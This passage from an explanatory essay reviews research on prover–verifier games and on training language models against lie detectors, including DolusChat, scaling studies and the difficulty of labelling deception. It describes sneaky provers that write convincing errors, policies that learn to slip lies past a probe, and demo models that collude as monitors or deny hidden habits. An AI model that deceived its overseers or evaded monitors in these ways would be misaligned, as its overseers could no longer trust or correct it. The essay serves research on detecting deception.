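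Experiments on debate, in which models or people argue for different answers, have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues' review cites a 2022 study in which debate did not make people with limited time more accurate. In a 2023 study, human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. A 2024 study found that language models trained only to be persuasive could help both people and weaker models judge correctly. Most of these experiments used questions about a story, and the arguments consisted largely of verified quotations. They provide less evidence about problems in which the judge has to follow difficult reasoning.

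### Helpful and deceptive provers

The prover–verifier game trains a generator, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker judge, the verifier, can check. Kirchner and colleagues use a large language model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role.

They define two properties that an ideal system would have:

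- Completeness: the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind.

If provers can represent any function, both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers respond. Language models cannot represent every function, so the experiments aim only for an approximation.

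Each round starts by training a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and all previous rounds. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. Its reward depends on the verifier's score relative to the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table gives examples.

| Solution | Relative score | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
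|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

A solution with a below-average score always receives −1, so both provers first have to become convincing. An alternative reward prioritised correctness for the helpful prover and incorrectness for the sneaky one, and under it the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise correct reasoning. If they are right, a small change in the generator's reward can determine whether the discriminator learns the intended distinction.

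With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. Its mistakes also became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single mistake in translating words into an equation. Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three different rewards. These provers also generally took longer to fool the later verifiers, so the improvement was not limited to the prover used in training.

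### What happens when people check the solutions

People also checked the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the checkers became slower and less accurate. With prover–verifier training, the checkers became faster and more accurate over the rounds at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

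In a pilot study with design flaws, the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. The result still points to a risk, because the training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. In a similarly flawed pilot, people showed no significant improvement when the policy's only reward was the verifier's score. A verifier can therefore become more robust without making solutions easier for people to check.

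### When the generator is the stronger model

These experiments partly test whether a judge can withstand a stronger generator. After the first round of training, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three new attacks for at least 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, some attacks kept working until the fourth round. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check.

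A larger verifier was not always better, since one the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a similar model, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Gao and colleagues found that the generator's size had little effect, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimising a 12-million-parameter reward model by about the same amount. In the attacks by Bukharin and colleagues, a much smaller generator defeated a very large judge. Relative size therefore seems to matter less than the examples the judge was trained on.

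All these tests relied on a known answer, a gold model or reviewers who could assess the result. None shows that a weaker judge would remain reliable where nobody can tell whether the stronger model is right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility will carry over from problems with known answers to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of school mathematics problems and did not test this.

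They also warn that training the prover's reasoning itself to satisfy a verifier could make the prover less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. They propose instead letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a proof people can check.

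## Does training against a lie detector make a model honest?

Kirchner and colleagues' warning about hidden intentions matters most when the verifier is meant to detect deception. One proposal is to train a model together with a discriminator that learns to recognise deception from labelled examples. On the training tasks, a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, but the model is penalised whenever the discriminator detects that it is deceiving. If the discriminator detects most attempts, honesty should become the easiest way to get a high total score.

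The proposal keeps the discriminator's labelled examples separate from the tasks where the penalty applies, and uses each of those tasks only once, to stop the discriminator from memorising the answers. Another set of tasks, not used to train either network, would show whether the model is becoming more honest.

The model might learn to evade the discriminator instead of becoming honest. Letting the discriminator read the model's internal states makes evasion harder, because the model would have to change how it processes information as well as what it writes. But the model could still learn internal states that look honest only under training conditions. Testing the model on unseen tasks would reveal this only if someone could identify deceptive answers without the discriminator.

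### A detector that helps with labelling

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tested a less direct version, in which the detector only influences the labels on the training data. Their starting point is the cost of supervision. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) points out that thoroughly checking one coding assistant's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. A developer would therefore like cheap labellers to do most of the labelling, with expensive ones checking only suspicious answers.

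For the experiment, Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, and the deceptive one denies that anything went wrong. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts provided, so nobody has to guess what the model intended.

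The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe on 5% of the dataset, using the correct labels. It reads the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of an answer.
2. Run the probe on the remaining answers. If it flags an answer, a costly labeller who can recognise lies reviews it. Otherwise a cheap labeller, who prefers lies to the truth, judges it.
3. Give an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The truthful answer in a pair wins with probability σ(R_truth − R_lie).
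4. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

Both labellers are formulas, not people. An undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for detected lies, but their formula yields 12%, which matches FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*.

The probe stays fixed, reads only the original model's activations, and never supplies a reward directly. The experiment is therefore not full co-training, and it doesn't test what would happen if the detector kept learning from the model's latest lies.

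With these rewards, the best possible policy still lies. If the detector catches a share t of a policy's lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. At t = 0.8 this is −0.4, compared with 1 for the truth, so a policy that tells ordinary lies would get more reward by being honest. But if the policy learned to get more than two-thirds of its lies past the detector, it would get more reward by lying.

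A developer might take this risk to save money. Suppose 1% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the truthful answers. The costly labellers then review 2,148 answers, which include 960 of the 1,200 lies. If they reviewed the same number at random, they would find about 21 lies. This comparison leaves out the labels needed to train the detector. The advantage also depends on lies being rare. In DolusChat, where half the answers are lies, Cundy and Gleave calculate that random checks could also make honesty more rewarding than lying.

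### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on the preferences, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first trains a reward model. The policy then generates eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. DPO, the baseline in the backdoor experiments, learns from the existing pairs without generating any answers.

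Both methods used a KL penalty, with weight β, relative to a reference model that had been trained on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the trained models lied, as classified by GPT-4o, whose labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

| Method | Lies the detector catches | KL penalty β | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
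| GRPO | about 68% | strong, up to 0.5 | about 25% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90% |
| DPO | 82% | 0.1 | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | any value tested | below 10% |

Before training, the model lied 22% of the time. Training against the detector could make it much more honest or more than four times as deceptive. With GRPO, the deception rate jumped as the detector got worse. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that the model lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught over 80% of lies, and more than 85% of the time when the detector caught 60% to 70%. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and never exceeded 65%.

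When the GRPO models lied, they nearly always evaded the detector used in their training. But many of these lies still received higher deception scores than truthful answers, so a lower threshold on the same probe could have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

### Why the conditions matter

The more lies the detector catches, the fewer undetected lies remain in the data, and the reward model can learn what gets past the detector only from those. With 60,000 pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies leaves 3,000 undetected, and one that catches 60% leaves 24,000. In Cundy and Gleave's measurements, a reward model that could predict each answer's assigned reward recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught around 60% of lies, but only 35% when the detector caught 88%.

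They doubt that this explains everything. When the detection rate dropped from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of undetected lies rose from 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. The incentive to lie may account for some of that jump, because once more than two-thirds of a policy's lies escape detection, lying increases its reward on average, and a small improvement in evasion can make lying worthwhile almost everywhere.

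The training method matters because GRPO samples several answers from the policy and reinforces the ones that score best. DPO trains on one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it harder for the policy to learn what separates undetected lies from detected ones, so it mostly learns the general preference in the data. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, the truthful answer still wins about two-thirds of the pairs, yet GRPO produced a policy that lied in more than 85% of its answers. Labels that favour honesty overall can still teach a policy to lie if it can search for lies the detector misses.

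The KL penalty limits how far this search can go. But when the detector caught about 68% of lies, even a model trained with a strong penalty lied about as often as it had before training, so the penalty seems to have preserved the model's existing honesty without adding to it. The penalty had little effect with DPO, or when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an off-policy method such as DPO, a strong KL penalty that keeps the model close to an honest one, and monitoring that plays no part in the labelling. Developers can reach the first target by lowering the detector's threshold, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. The other recommendations may be harder to follow, because on-policy methods, which train on a model's own answers, usually perform better, and they note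 that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties.

### Larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave both took part, so this is not an independent replication. The researchers used a method related to GRPO and continually adjusted the KL penalty so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

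The main measure was the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped a fixed detector. When the detector used for labelling caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the result for the largest model came from a single training run. Better detectors again led to more honest policies, but the change was more gradual than in 2025.

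Larger models were also more honest before training. The smallest deceived around 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. With weaker detectors, larger reward models were better at reproducing the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, which should have made the policies worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the greater honesty of the larger reference models compensated for this. The results are encouraging for large models that start out mostly honest, but they provide little evidence about a large model that starts out deceptive.

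The new study also suggests that the earlier one undercounted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers of one 8-billion-parameter policy twice. It rated 57.5% of them deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74.0% under new instructions that also covered misleading omissions. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the verdict under the new instructions in 28 cases.

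They also tested a cheaper procedure that gives every flagged answer a negative reward without consulting a labeller. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this left 10% to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected, about the same as the standard procedure. Cundy and Gleave had seen early signs that false alarms in the cheaper version could increase lying, but the larger study did not find this.

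Detectors worked less well on unfamiliar data. When the probe was trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. At the highest detection rates, a probe trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself. A developer can therefore keep the detection rate high on a new task only by accepting so many false alarms that the detector saves little labour.

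### What a new probe would find

Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept the detector fixed during training, but they checked whether an outdated probe explained the undetected lies. They trained new probes on the activations of the finished 8- and 70-billion-parameter policies, and the measured rates of undetected deception hardly changed.

This is a useful check, but the new probes learned from the same kind of prepared examples as the old probe. A co-trained detector would instead learn from the policy's own lies, which someone would first have to identify.

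Another test suggests that prepared examples of lies may be a poor substitute for spontaneous ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues had models generate deceptive answers, most of them after an explicit instruction to deceive and some without one. The probe scored the deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt between 90% and 100% of the time for instructed lies, but between 53% and 72% of the time for spontaneous ones, where guessing would give 50%. At its working threshold, the probe flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one.

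These lies were often subtle, and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is faulty. Some of the answers may not have been deceptive, in which case the judge mislabelled them. Without trustworthy labels, nobody can tell how much of the failure is due to the probe.

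### Finding examples of real deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector for this, researchers need answers they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

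Behaviour can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and Smith and colleagues put a GAN's generator in the same category. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similar experiments on language models would vary what the model has reason to believe and observe whether its answers change. By this standard, a policy rewarded for lies in DolusChat may have learned only a habit.

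Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents after a security breach. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, though the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

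A prompt may also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. If the instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

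Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems:

- Researchers could label an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works for many current models, but a detector tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model never writes down.
- They could train a detector to find statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
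- They could train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief. They would first need to confirm that the training had worked, and the model's own answers are poor evidence if it is lying.
- They could study models that act as well as talk, since an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues find this promising, although such behaviour can have many other explanations.

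They argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones, not that such detectors will fail. Cundy and Gleave avoid most of these difficulties by defining deception as contradicting the facts in the prompt. This makes their measurements much clearer, but even for their best policies, they have shown only that the policies rarely contradict those facts.

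### The case for reading internal states

Smith and colleagues' objections apply to detectors of any kind. FAR.AI's Deception Team still expects detectors that read internal states to do better than those that read only text, and explains why in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026).

The team built three models to show what a text-only monitor could miss. The first was an accurate safety monitor, except that it always approved its own dangerous answers. The second gave a faulty solution to a programming problem and persuaded a weaker model to accept it. The third had a secret habit of using the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and convincingly denied it. Because the team trained all three to behave this way, the models show that such failures are possible but not how often they would arise.

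According to the team, a model that deceives strategically probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth, because otherwise it could not keep its story consistent. A probe could read that information without being as capable as the model. A linear probe also has no goals, so it cannot collude with the model. But it can miss information that the model encodes in a more complex way, and the team considers the probe's performance on unfamiliar data an open problem.

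Smith and colleagues are less sure that a common signal exists. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even if no part of the program represents that idea. It can find each move through a separate search. Deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single internal cause.

The FAR.AI team also argues that models will find it harder to evade a probe than a text monitor during ordinary reinforcement learning, for two reasons. Internal representations support many abilities, so suppressing them tends to damage performance, and training usually puts less pressure on them than on the output. The first reason could still hold when a developer trains against the probe, but the second becomes much weaker. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the probe affected training only through the labels, and training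 with GRPO still produced lies that the probe missed. CycleGAN likewise learned to hide information because its loss rewarded doing so.

The team's view also rests on its own experiments, in which models adapted surprisingly little to probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe apparently the same work more cautiously. They report that models can learn to evade a deception probe placed directly in the reward, but that a strong enough KL penalty, or enough weight on the probe's output, prevents this. The FAR.AI team itself says that lie detectors are not yet ready to be used to train models for honesty. For now, it mainly wants to use them to catch deception during safety evaluations and to add a layer of monitoring after release.
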